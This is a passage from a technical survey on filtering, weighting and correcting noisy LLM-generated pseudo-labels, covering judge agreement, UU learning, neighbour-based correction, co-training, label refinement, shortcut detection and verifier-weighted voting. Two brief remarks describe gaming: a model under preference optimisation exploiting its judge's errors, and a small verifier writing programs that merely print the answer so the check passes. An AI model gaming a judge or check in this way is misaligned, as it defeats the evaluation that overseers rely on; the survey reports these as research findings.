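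Ruan and colleagues also treat the labellers' errors as independent once the true label is known, which was not the case for Scarinci and colleagues' judges. If several judges share a mistake, the method counts it as several pieces of evidence. In self-training, the labeller also changes every round, and its new errors may fall on different kinds of message. The company would then need new gold labels to estimate the error rates again.

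## Filtering, weighting and correcting pseudo-labels

A company that cannot afford many gold labels can use models to find doubtful pseudo-labels, then drop them, give them less weight or replace them. This requires a signal that separates wrong labels from right ones, such as a second model's disagreement or the labels of similar examples. Every such signal misses some errors, which stay in the training data.

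### Agreement between two judges

The merchant-matching study described earlier, *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges*, measured how well agreement works as a signal. Its two judges, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled 2,000 payment descriptions. For each one, a judge saw about 20 shop records and either selected one or abstained. If both judges confidently selected the same record, that record became the label. If both abstained, the label was "no match", meaning that none of the records was right. The other descriptions went to a pile for human review. The researchers compared the labels with those of experts:

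| Kept labels | Number | Wrong | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 938 | 5 | 99.47% |
| No match | 695 | 46 | 93.38% |
| All | 1,633 | 51 | 96.88% |

Coverage was 81.7%. The overall purity looks high, but nine in ten of the errors were false no-match labels.

A stricter confidence threshold made these errors more common. Only selections come with a confidence, and the system treats a selection below the threshold as an abstention. Suppose both judges select the right shop with a confidence of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.80, the description gets the correct match label, but with a threshold of 0.86, both selections become abstentions and the description gets an incorrect "no match" label.

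The researchers avoided this by using two thresholds. They accepted a match above 0.86 and counted a selection as an abstention below 0.80, so the shop with a confidence of 0.83 goes to human review. When they raised the second threshold to 0.86, the match labels stayed the same, but the system added 64 no-match labels, 40 of them wrong, and overall purity fell to 94.64%.

The 46 false no-match labels in the table survived even when the researchers removed the confidence threshold completely. In 43 of these cases neither judge had selected a record, so there was no confidence for a threshold to act on. (In the other three, a selection must have failed one of the system's other checks, such as whether the addresses agreed.)

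These shared mistakes were far more common than chance would predict. A correct record existed for 1,304 of the descriptions. Used alone at the same thresholds, the judges gave 88 and 69 of these a false no-match label. If their errors were independent, both would go wrong on about

88 × 69 / 1,304 ≈ 5

descriptions. The actual number was 46. Two further models found the right record for 22 of these between them, but all four models failed on the other 24. Human review of the disagreements would not have caught any of the 46, because labels on which the judges agree never reach the review pile.

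The filter also skewed the kept set toward no-match labels, which made up 43% of it, although only 35% of all the descriptions had no match. No student was trained on the labels, so the effect of the skew and of the 46 errors is unknown.

### Learning from two impure groups

Asano and colleagues keep all the pseudo-labelled examples, rather than filtering some out, and correct the loss for labelling errors. Their method, unlabelled-unlabelled (UU) learning, treats each of the two groups of pseudo-labelled examples as a mixture of both classes.

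Suppose 80% of the messages that a language model labelled "complaint" are complaints, and so are 30% of those it labelled "other". Let A and B be the average of some quantity over these two groups, and let P and N be its unknown averages over the true complaints and the true non-complaints. Then

A = 0.8P + 0.2N

B = 0.3P + 0.7N

and solving for the unknowns gives

P = 1.4A − 0.4B

N = 1.6B − 0.6A

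If the quantity is the loss, the developers can estimate its value on correctly labelled data without knowing which labels are wrong. They need only the two percentages and the overall share of complaints.

UU learning can remove errors that ordinary training would reproduce. Suppose the language model mislabels 60% of all complaints as "other", regardless of their topic. A student model trained on these labels will tend to call complaints "other" too. UU learning corrects for the imbalance because the missed complaints are a random sample of all complaints.

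The correction fails when the errors depend on the content. If all the sarcastic complaints are in the "other" group, they enter N with a weight of 1.6 and P with a weight of −0.4. Training then pushes the classifier more strongly than ordinary training would to call them "other".

UU learning also needs the two groups to differ clearly. If 52% of one group and 48% of the other were complaints, the first formula would become P = 13A − 12B, which would greatly magnify any chance difference between the groups. The subtracted terms also let a model push the estimated loss below zero by memorising examples. Asano and colleagues used a version of the loss that penalises this.

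The separate classifier in their loop, outlined in the first section, trains with the corrected loss before it relabels the data. They ran the loop for five rounds.

Asano and colleagues estimated the percentages from only 50 gold labels. With 25 in each group, an estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points, yet the final accuracy was usually close to what they got with the exact percentages.

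GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini supplied the initial labels for three hard tasks (the sentiment of posts about COVID-19, patents on green plastics and how strongly molecules bind to a protein). Accuracy on these tasks rose over the five rounds. When these models instead criticised and revised their own answers, they improved slightly on sentiment and got worse on the other two tasks.

The quality of the first labels mattered, but it did not alone determine how much refinement helped. Refinement improved GPT-4o's labels for the molecules, which were only about 55% accurate at first, but helped little with a small Gemma model's labels for fake news, which started at about 60%.

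From the second round on, the errors in the labels come from the classifier itself. These errors are likely to depend on the text, which makes the assumption behind the formula harder to defend. Accuracy still rose, so this did not ruin the results, but Asano and colleagues did not check whether particular kinds of error remained.

### Borrowing labels from similar examples

Another group of methods corrects a label using the labels of similar examples. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) calls this neighbour-based correction and notes that it assumes similar examples usually share a label.

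Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, developed a method of this type called SiDyP. A language model labels the data once, and a smaller BERT classifier trains on the labels. SiDyP then corrects the classifier's predictions:

1. During BERT's training, record how far each example's internal representation lies from those typical of its assigned label. Examples that stay far away or move around a lot are suspects.
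2. For every example, find the most similar texts among those that are not suspects, and use their labels as candidates. If one candidate has enough support, keep only that one. Otherwise keep two or more, with weights.
3. Train a second model to recover the true label from the text and the noisy label. This is a diffusion model, which starts from random scores for the classes and refines them in small steps.
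4. During this training, raise the weight of a candidate whenever the second model predicts it.

If the nearest neighbours of a sarcastic "thanks a lot" are ordinary complaints, "complaint" becomes a candidate and may replace the wrong label. But if the neighbours are other sarcastic messages with the same wrong label, all the evidence supports keeping it.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of noise on SemEval, where the task is to name the relationship between two words in a sentence. About half the labels were wrong in each case:

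| Source of the wrong labels | BERT alone | With SiDyP |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the other classes | 65.1% | 74.3% |
| Dependent on the text | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.6% | 64.3% |
| Always the same wrong class | 41.0% | 59.6% |

The language model's errors did more harm than random errors but less than errors that always assigned one wrong class. This agrees with Khan and Misri's evidence that real errors are partly systematic. SiDyP helped in every case, but accuracy was still lowest with the most systematic errors.

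The gains were smaller where the labels were better. On a news-topic dataset, SiDyP raised BERT's accuracy from 71.2% to 72.7%, below the 74.0% that Llama scored by labelling the test texts directly. The list of candidate labels accounted for only part of the improvement. Using a single fixed candidate for each example lowered accuracy on SemEval from 64.3% to 62.7%.

Neighbours can also show where a labeller is unreliable. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied networks of linked documents, such as papers that cite each other. GPT-3.5 labelled 64.7% of papers about databases correctly, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another. A single error rate for the whole class would greatly underestimate the errors in the second cluster.

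The CANE method estimates the reliability of each class in each cluster without gold labels. GPT-3.5 labels 50 documents per class, chosen from the centres of the clusters. For some of these documents, CANE measures how many labelled neighbours have the same label. A neighbour is a document that is either linked or similar in content. The average agreement, R, is the estimated reliability.

A separate network then trains on GPT-3.5's labels and adds its own confident predictions to the training set, which makes this stage self-training. The threshold for adding a prediction is

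threshold = base threshold + α(1 − R)

For example, with a base of 0.80 and α at 0.15, a prediction needs a confidence of 0.815 where R is 0.9 and 0.92 where R is 0.2. CANE also replaces an existing label if the network predicts a different one and enough neighbours support that prediction. It requires more support where R is high.

Thapaliya and colleagues report that their method, CANE, was more accurate than the best earlier method in eight of ten comparisons. Its reliability estimate contributed little to this, since removing it lowered average accuracy by only 0.49 points. Of the labels that CANE changed, 56.8% became correct. The rest ended up wrong, whether or not they had been right before, but the changes raised overall label accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons.

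The estimate misses the same kind of error as SiDyP. If GPT-3.5 gives a whole cluster the same wrong label, the neighbours agree perfectly and R is close to 1, so CANE protects least against noise where the labels are worst. Thapaliya and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but it had little effect on their datasets, where estimates based on gold labels gave almost the same final accuracy.

### Weighting each label

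A method can also keep every pseudo-label but vary how much each one influences training. Rahman and Caragea (2025) did this in *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* with two classifiers, each of which weighted the pseudo-labels used to train the other. Phi-3, a language model with 14 billion parameters, generated the pseudo-labels, which stayed fixed throughout.

1. Split a small set of gold labels in half, and train one classifier on each half.
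2. After every pass through the data, record the probability that each classifier gives to Phi-3's label for each example. Call the average of these probabilities c and their standard deviation v.
3. Restart both classifiers and train them on all the pseudo-labels. Classifier 2 multiplies the loss on each example by c + v from classifier 1, and classifier 1 multiplies it by c − v from classifier 2.
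4. Update c and v after each pass.
5. Finish by training each classifier on its half of the gold labels, and average their predictions.

If both classifiers have the same c and v for an example, the weights look like this:

| Kind of label | c | v | Weight for classifier 2 | Weight for classifier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Ambiguous | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
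| Implausible | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Both classifiers train on the plausible labels and mostly ignore the implausible ones. Only one trains heavily on the ambiguous labels, which keeps the two from becoming identical.

Across three datasets of reviews and questions, two classifiers trained on the same Phi-3 labels without weights had an average error rate of 37.2%. Weighting reduced this to 33.0%. With gold labels instead of Phi-3's, the error rate was 29.8%, so weighting closed about 57% of the gap. Most of the benefit came from the weights, since a single classifier trained with one of the two weights chosen at random for each example had an error rate of only 33.9%.

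The initial weights come from classifiers that have seen only gold labels, so they may spot Phi-3's systematic mistakes. But if the gold labels contain no sarcastic complaints, the classifiers may misread sarcasm as Phi-3 does and give its wrong labels a high weight. If every gold complaint starts with "Ref:", both halves support the shortcut of treating that prefix as a sign of a complaint.

The updates could also reinforce wrong labels. As a classifier learns a wrong label, it gives that label a higher probability and passes a higher weight for it to the other classifier. This would be a form of confirmation bias, even though the labels never change. This is an inference from the method, since Rahman and Caragea did not track the weights of wrong labels over time. They found that correct labels generally had higher weights than wrong ones.

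### Replacing labels with better answers

Correction is harder when the label is a whole solution or a piece of code. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025), a small model wrote answers for training a larger one. In most of the experiments, a second version of the small model, trained on pairs that included a gold answer, picked the better of two answers.

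Each round of iterative label refinement works as follows:

1. Split the training answers in half and train a copy of the larger model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it did not train on.
3. Have the judge compare every new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the data per round.
5. Train the larger model from scratch on the revised data.

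The split in step 1 matters because a model tends to repeat wrong answers it has memorised. A copy that never saw a particular wrong answer is more likely to correct it. This works for isolated mistakes, but if the small model makes the same type of error throughout the data, a model trained on either half will learn that error.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt argue that the data improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That holds only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. Suppose the new answer is the only correct one for 200 questions, and the old answer is the only correct one for 100. A judge that is right 60% of the time gains 120 correct answers and loses 40. Later, when the data are better, the new answer might be the only correct one for 100 questions, and the old answer for 150. The same judge then gains 60 correct answers and loses 60, so the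 data stop improving.

In four experiments with mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, refinement improved the larger model more than direct preference optimisation did. Preference optimisation helped little or not at all when both the answers and the comparisons were unreliable. It needed a strong penalty to stop the model from exploiting the judge's errors, and that penalty also kept the model close to its flawed starting point. Preference training did much better than imitation in the product experiment described earlier, but the imitation data in that experiment contained no corrections.

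When the researchers replaced 15% of the answers each round without having the judge compare them first, the model got worse. This is surprising if the new answers were better on average, and the researchers suspect that uncurated model output degrades training in other ways.

They also tested refinement with people, who had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two. One person explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Accuracy rose over both rounds of refinement, while with preference optimisation it either levelled off or improved slowly.

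### How much of the gap to gold labels remains

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model label the data, then trained a separate classifier, RoBERTa, on those labels once. They report that filtering and ensembles recovered only 60–75% of the accuracy lost by using these labels instead of gold ones.

Both methods use Qwen's output to find doubtful labels and then replace them with gold or human labels. Entropy filtering picks the labels for which Qwen's predictions were least certain. The ensemble method prompts Qwen several times for each label, with different examples each time, and picks the cases where the answer changes.

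| Dataset | Gold labels | Qwen's labels | Entropy filtering | Ensemble | Gap closed by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 57% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 68% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 84% |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 73% |

The figure of 60–75% roughly fits the ensemble but not entropy filtering, which left accuracy slightly lower than before on three of the four datasets. Replacing a label with a gold one should not lower accuracy, so some of the decline is probably variation between training runs, which was large for the tweets. But the result suggests that Qwen was often certain about the labels that hurt accuracy most.

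Lu and Smith also write that neither method made training more stable, but in their own results for the manifestos, the ensemble did. Only 30% of RoBERTa's predictions stayed the same across five training runs with Qwen's labels. With the ensemble, 82% did, the same as with gold labels.

They explain the remaining gap by splitting the student's error into two parts:

student's error ≈ distance from the true labels to the labeller's + distance from the labeller's labels to the student's

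More pseudo-labels reduce only the second part. The first part stays the same however many texts the model labels. (It includes random errors too, which do less harm.)

Rahman and Caragea's weights recovered 57%, which is close to this range, but the figures are not directly comparable. Lu and Smith collected human labels for every case the ensemble flagged as doubtful, while the weighting method needed only a small set of gold labels at the start.

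### Which errors have to be independent

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes errors that are equally likely everywhere, errors that depend only on the true class, and errors that depend on the example itself. UU learning is built for errors that depend only on the class. The other methods can handle some errors that depend on the example, but they rely on independence of a different kind:

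| Method | What has to be independent | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges | One judge's errors from the other's | Mistakes both judges make |
| Ensemble of prompts | Errors from the examples in the prompt | The same mistake under every prompt |
| UU learning | Errors from the text, within each true class | Mistakes on one kind of message |
| SiDyP and CANE | Errors on neighbouring examples | One wrong label across a neighbourhood |
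| Weighted co-training | The labeller's errors from those of classifiers trained on gold labels | Shortcuts that also fit the gold labels |
| Iterative label refinement | The judge's errors from those in the data | Wrong answers the judge prefers |

None of these methods needs completely independent judges. Two judges that share some mistakes can still catch the ones they don't share, as the merchant-matching results show. The ensembles of probes discussed earlier failed on some tasks because most of their members followed the same wrong feature.

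Entropy filtering and retraining on a student's most confident examples both rely on the model being less certain when it is wrong. The retraining worked well for Liu and colleagues because the confident labels happened to be mostly correct.

Language models rarely make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models that shared a developer or architecture, and for pairs in which both models were accurate. A company can therefore improve its checks by choosing judges from different developers, but upgrading both judges may reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share they have in common. The problem is worse in self-training because the model that checks the labels is usually a successor of the one that wrote them and has trained on its mistakes,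 so removing those mistakes requires evidence from outside the models.

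## Adding evidence that separates the rule from the shortcut

If two models both mistake "PZ*MARLOWS" for a café, neither can correct the other, but a business register that lists Marlow's as a shoe shop shows that both are wrong. Several methods add this kind of evidence to training. Some alter examples so that the rule and the shortcut give different labels. Others run automated checks or pay for gold labels where they are likely to matter most.

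### Writing a shortcut as a program

A developer can test a cue by deleting it, but first someone has to suspect it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for classifiers trained on gold labels. Their main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The third case has the label "neutral". The procedure has five steps:

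1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a condition that a computer can run, such as "the hypothesis contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'".
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, looks for conditions that don't match their description, and GPT-4o rewrites them.
3. A program runs every condition on 5,000 labelled examples. It keeps a pattern if one label is clearly more common when the pattern is present, and if this also holds in a separate part of the data.
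4. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen labels the new text without seeing the intended label.
5. If the rewriting lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average, and the drop is statistically significant, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

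GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten of them reached step 4. BERT relied on nine of those ten, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, relied on six. Word overlap had the largest effect. BERT tended to answer "implied" when the two sentences shared more than two words, and removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15 points. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

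The pattern that failed the test on both models had the strongest link to a label in the data. It combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. However, removing this pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as removing negation did. The test used only 27 sentence pairs, so it may have been too small.

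One full run cost $9.54 in language model fees, mostly for the rewriting. A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

Step 3 needs gold labels because pseudo-labels may already follow the shortcut. The search also finds only shortcuts that someone can write as a short condition, so it would miss one based on a sarcastic tone.

### Training on balanced groups

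Developers can use the same conditions to sort the training data into groups, such as neutral examples with a negation word. If they take the same number of examples from each group, negation no longer predicts the label.

Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups with several training methods. The most successful one for language inference trains a small extra model that takes only the patterns as input, and combines its predictions with BERT's during training, so that BERT gains little by learning the patterns itself. On HANS, a test set designed to detect models that rely on word overlap, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary examples fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher and improved less, from 74.5% to 78.6%.

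They also trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, where mentions of race or religion can act as shortcuts. Retraining only BERT's final layer on the balanced groups worked best here. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers reached 70.1% on the worst group with the same kind of retraining, but they needed people to mark which comments mentioned which group.

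A simpler search for single words linked to a label, followed by the same statistical test, reached 68.2%, so GPT-4o's more complex patterns helped with this training method. With the extra-model method, a plain list of single words did better than GPT-4o's patterns (69.3% versus 66.0%).

### Editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

SNLI, another language-inference dataset, contains many hypotheses that begin "Nobody is", because this is an easy way to write a contradiction. A small model called ELECTRA reached 61.6% accuracy on SNLI without ever seeing the premise, while guessing would give about 33%. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for the word pairs responsible by giving each pair w and label l the score

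log(number of times w appears with l) × log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor in the score grows with the number of examples, and the second with how much the word pair raises the probability of the label. A third of all labels are "contradiction". "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always with that label, so it scores about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2. "In the" appears with that label about 13,900 times but raises its probability only from 33% to 42%, so it scores about 9.5 × 0.23 = 2.2. The standard version of this score uses the count instead of its logarithm, and it ranked "in the" first.

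GPT-5-mini then edited the premises of examples that contained the highest-scoring pairs. One premise describes two boys jumping on a trampoline, and its hypothesis is "The boys are outside." Adding "inside" to the premise changes the label from "implied" to "contradiction". Each hypothesis now appears with two different labels, so a model that ignores the premise must get one of them wrong.

The training set contained 14,631 original examples and their edited versions. Román Jaimes mixed these with an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each of three passes, to preserve the model's performance on ordinary data.

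| Training | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Edited pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Further training on edited pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Edited pairs mixed with ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary examples avoided most of the loss in the first column without lowering the second. The rise to 81.0% is harder to interpret because the same language models produced the training pairs and the test pairs. GPT-5-mini wrote every edit, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each one. If GPT-5-mini misinterpreted a sentence when editing it, it could easily repeat the mistake when judging the edit.

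The edits may also have introduced a new shortcut. GPT-5-mini was instructed to turn every example into either an implication or a contradiction, so no edited premise should have the label "neutral". If the edited premises have a recognisable style, a model can learn that this style means "not neutral", which would raise its test score. No experiment checked for this, but one could by using a test set edited by people. Ravuru and Srivastava kept GPT-4o's rewrites out of training, partly because such data can introduce its own patterns.

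Building the training set took at least 44,000 calls to language models, counting one to write each edit and two to judge it. The method also needs correct labels for the original examples and a task in which a small edit can change the answer.

### Running a check before the vote

In majority voting, a wrong answer can win because it is popular. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* changes the vote by giving more weight to answers that pass a check. For each of the 64 sampled solutions to a mathematics problem, a verifier model writes a short Python program that recomputes the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets ω votes instead of one:

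votes for an answer = unverified solutions + ω × verified solutions

Suppose 40 solutions give the answer 12 and 24 give the answer 15. Four solutions in the first group and twelve in the second pass the check. With ω = 5, the answer 12 gets 36 + 20 = 56 votes and 15 gets 12 + 60 = 72, so 15 becomes the label. Training then continues as in TTRL.

The researchers compared this method with TTRL on five small models and three problem sets. It scored higher in all 15 cases, though most of the gains were modest. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 20.8% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The check changed the winning answer on about 13% of MATH-500 problems and 5% of AIME problems.

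The verifier judged only 73% of solutions correctly, so discarding every unverified solution worked worse than giving the verified ones extra votes. When the verifier judged solutions without Python, the AIME score was 18.3%, so running the code accounted for about half of the gain.

A separate coding model acted as verifier in these tests, so some of the improvement could have come from its knowledge. The researchers therefore let each model verify its own solutions:

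| AIME 2024 score | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 15.8% | 13.3% | 36.4% |
| Model verifies itself | 16.7% | 16.9% | 39.8% |
| Separate verifier | 20.8% | 17.1% | 40.0% |

They conclude that the gain comes from verification itself. This fits the results for two of the models, but Qwen2.5-Math lost most of its gain without the separate verifier.

Checks helped much more on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated each solution into formal statements, and a logic solver tested whether those statements were consistent with the puzzle. With these checks, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

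With 64 solutions per problem, verification used 61% more tokens than TTRL and took 26% longer. With only 16 solutions, it used 60% fewer tokens and still reached 20.0% on AIME. (The researchers didn't report TTRL with 16 solutions, so some of this saving may be possible without verification.)

The method needs a capable verifier. One with 0.5 billion parameters often wrote programs that just printed the solution's answer, which made the check meaningless, and the average score fell below TTRL's. The correct answer must also be among the sampled ones, since extra votes can't help an answer that no solution gives. Above all, a program must be able to check the answer, which rules out tasks such as judging whether a customer is unhappy.

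### Buying the labels that change training most

When no program can check the answers, a developer may still be able to afford gold labels for some questions. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose those questions. They also trained models on majority votes, and measured how much a gold label would change the update.

As in TTRL, each answer gets an upward or downward push. Its exact size is

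(its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

Wang, Lu and colleagues calculate the pushes twice, once with the majority label and once with the gold label. They then square the differences, add them up and take the square root to get the corrective advantage gap.

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question. Two match the majority label, which is wrong, and one of the others is correct. Training on the majority label gives the two matching answers a push of +1.73 each and the correct one −0.58. Training on the gold label gives the correct answer +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The Euclidean distance between these two sets of eight pushes is 4.41. If none of the eight answers were correct, the gold label would give no push and the distance would be 2.83. If the majority label were right, the distance would be zero. A gold label therefore tends to be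 most useful when the model sometimes finds the right answer but the majority label is wrong.

Calculating the gap requires the gold label, so a developer can't use the gap to decide which questions to label. The researchers' method, CARE, uses two small neural networks that take in the spread of the answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations. The first network selects the majority labels most likely to be right, usually a quarter of them, and CARE trains on these with reduced weight. The second predicts the gap for the remaining questions. CARE gets gold labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all questions, and leaves the rest out of training.

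The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of Qwen3:

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Gold for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Gold for the 20% with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
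| Gold for all questions | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding gold labels for random questions barely helped, because the model still trained on wrong votes for many of the others. CARE did better than selection by the true gap, but it also left out most of the doubtful votes, which the other methods kept, so the comparison doesn't show that its predictions were better than the true values. Random selection also improved when the researchers removed all the votes and trained only on the gold labels. The choice of questions still mattered, since CARE got worse when they replaced its second network with random selection.

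Another experiment suggests that wrong majority votes are the main cause of collapse. Training became stable when the researchers used gold labels only to remove questions whose majority label was wrong. On logic puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.4% with votes alone, 10.5% with random gold labels, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with gold labels throughout.

CARE's budget is about 3,500 gold labels for each pass through the 17,398 training questions. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on eight processors took 22.2 hours with CARE and 20.5 hours with random selection. CARE needs annotators who can respond during training, because it chooses about 13 new questions from every batch of 64. In the experiments, the answers already existed, so there was no wait for annotation.

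### A verifier trained on 200 answers

A much smaller number of gold labels can train a model to recognise correct solutions. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) started with 200 mathematics problems with known answers. They had a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each problem and marked its solution right or wrong by checking the answer against the known one. They then trained a second copy of the model on the 200 marked solutions to act as a verifier.

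The original model then wrote solutions to 100,000 problems without known answers. The verifier accepted 34,731 of them, and the researchers kept the 2,911 it was most certain about. They measured certainty by entropy, which is low when the verifier puts nearly all its probability on one word. They then trained the original model on these solutions and the 200 labelled problems.

| Training data | Accuracy |
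|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| Plus all 100,000 solutions | 25.6% |
| Plus the 34,731 accepted solutions | 27.4% |
| Plus the 2,911 most certain ones | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems instead | 30.6% |

The test had 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about four points, and the exact ranking is uncertain. In a second experiment, a larger model wrote short programs to answer questions about pictures, and the pattern was similar. Accuracy was 52.2% without training, 54.1% with 200 labels and a verifier, and 54.5% with 2,000 labels.

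Kato and colleagues used more than 200 labels in total. They used another 500 labelled mathematics problems to decide when to stop training and how many solutions to keep, and another 891 labelled questions in the picture experiment. The method also needs enough computing power to generate all the solutions, and enough unlabelled problems to be able to discard 97% of those solutions.

The 200 labels must cover the kinds of mistake that matter. At an accuracy of about 25%, only about 50 of the first 200 solutions would have been correct, which gives the verifier few examples of a good solution. If a type of error doesn't appear among the other 150 or so, no gold label marks it as wrong, and the verifier may miss it because the verifier started as a copy of the model that makes the error.

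### Which payment records to label

The bank in the café example should label shops whose names have the "PZ*" prefix but are otherwise uninformative. It can find them by deleting the prefix and checking which records the model can no longer classify confidently. The model's confidence with the prefix present would not reveal them, since their pseudo-labels passed the threshold.

Suppose 200 of the 500 cafés in the archive have uninformative names, as do the 300 other shops that the model wrongly labelled "café". If the bank randomly checks 100 of these 500 records with uninformative names, it will find about 60 wrong labels, compared with about 33 if it randomly checks 100 of all 900 kept records. A random audit of the whole archive is still better for estimating the overall error rate, but it finds fewer of the labels that teach the shortcut.

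What the bank does with the 400 unchecked records matters as well:

| Treatment of the 500 records | Café share among prefixed training records |
|---|---|
| Keep every label as "café" | 88% |
| Correct the 100 checked records, keep the other 400 as "café" | 82% |
| Correct the 100, drop the other 400 | 70% |
| Correct the 100, count each five times, drop the other 400 | 58% |

Correcting 100 labels helps little if 400 doubtful ones stay in the training set, much as random gold labels did little to help the models trained on votes. Counting each checked record five times makes the sample represent the whole group and lowers the share to 58%, the true figure for these shops. If the bank then labels the 100 shops whose names only suggest their trade, which were left out before, the share falls to 52.7%, the same as if every label in the archive were correct.

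The labels have to come from something other than the text. A person who sees only "PZ*MARLOWS" must guess what the shop sells, and may well guess "café" because of the prefix. Rewording the text would not show what it sells either. The bank could look up the shop's address in a business register, check its website or telephone it. A program could do the register lookup automatically, but some records have no address, and several shops may share one.

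Even with correct labels, a model can't classify Marlow's from its name alone. But it will learn that only about 40% of prefixed shops with uninformative names are cafés, which should stop it from confidently labeling more of them as cafés in the next round. To get individual shops right, the bank also has to give the model each shop's address or register entry.

The bank should also avoid checking only the shops that are easy to find. If the register lists most cafés but few workshops, the checked records will contain too many cafés, and counting each one five times will multiply the error. When a shop in the sample isn't in the register, telephoning the shop is better than replacing it with a listed one.
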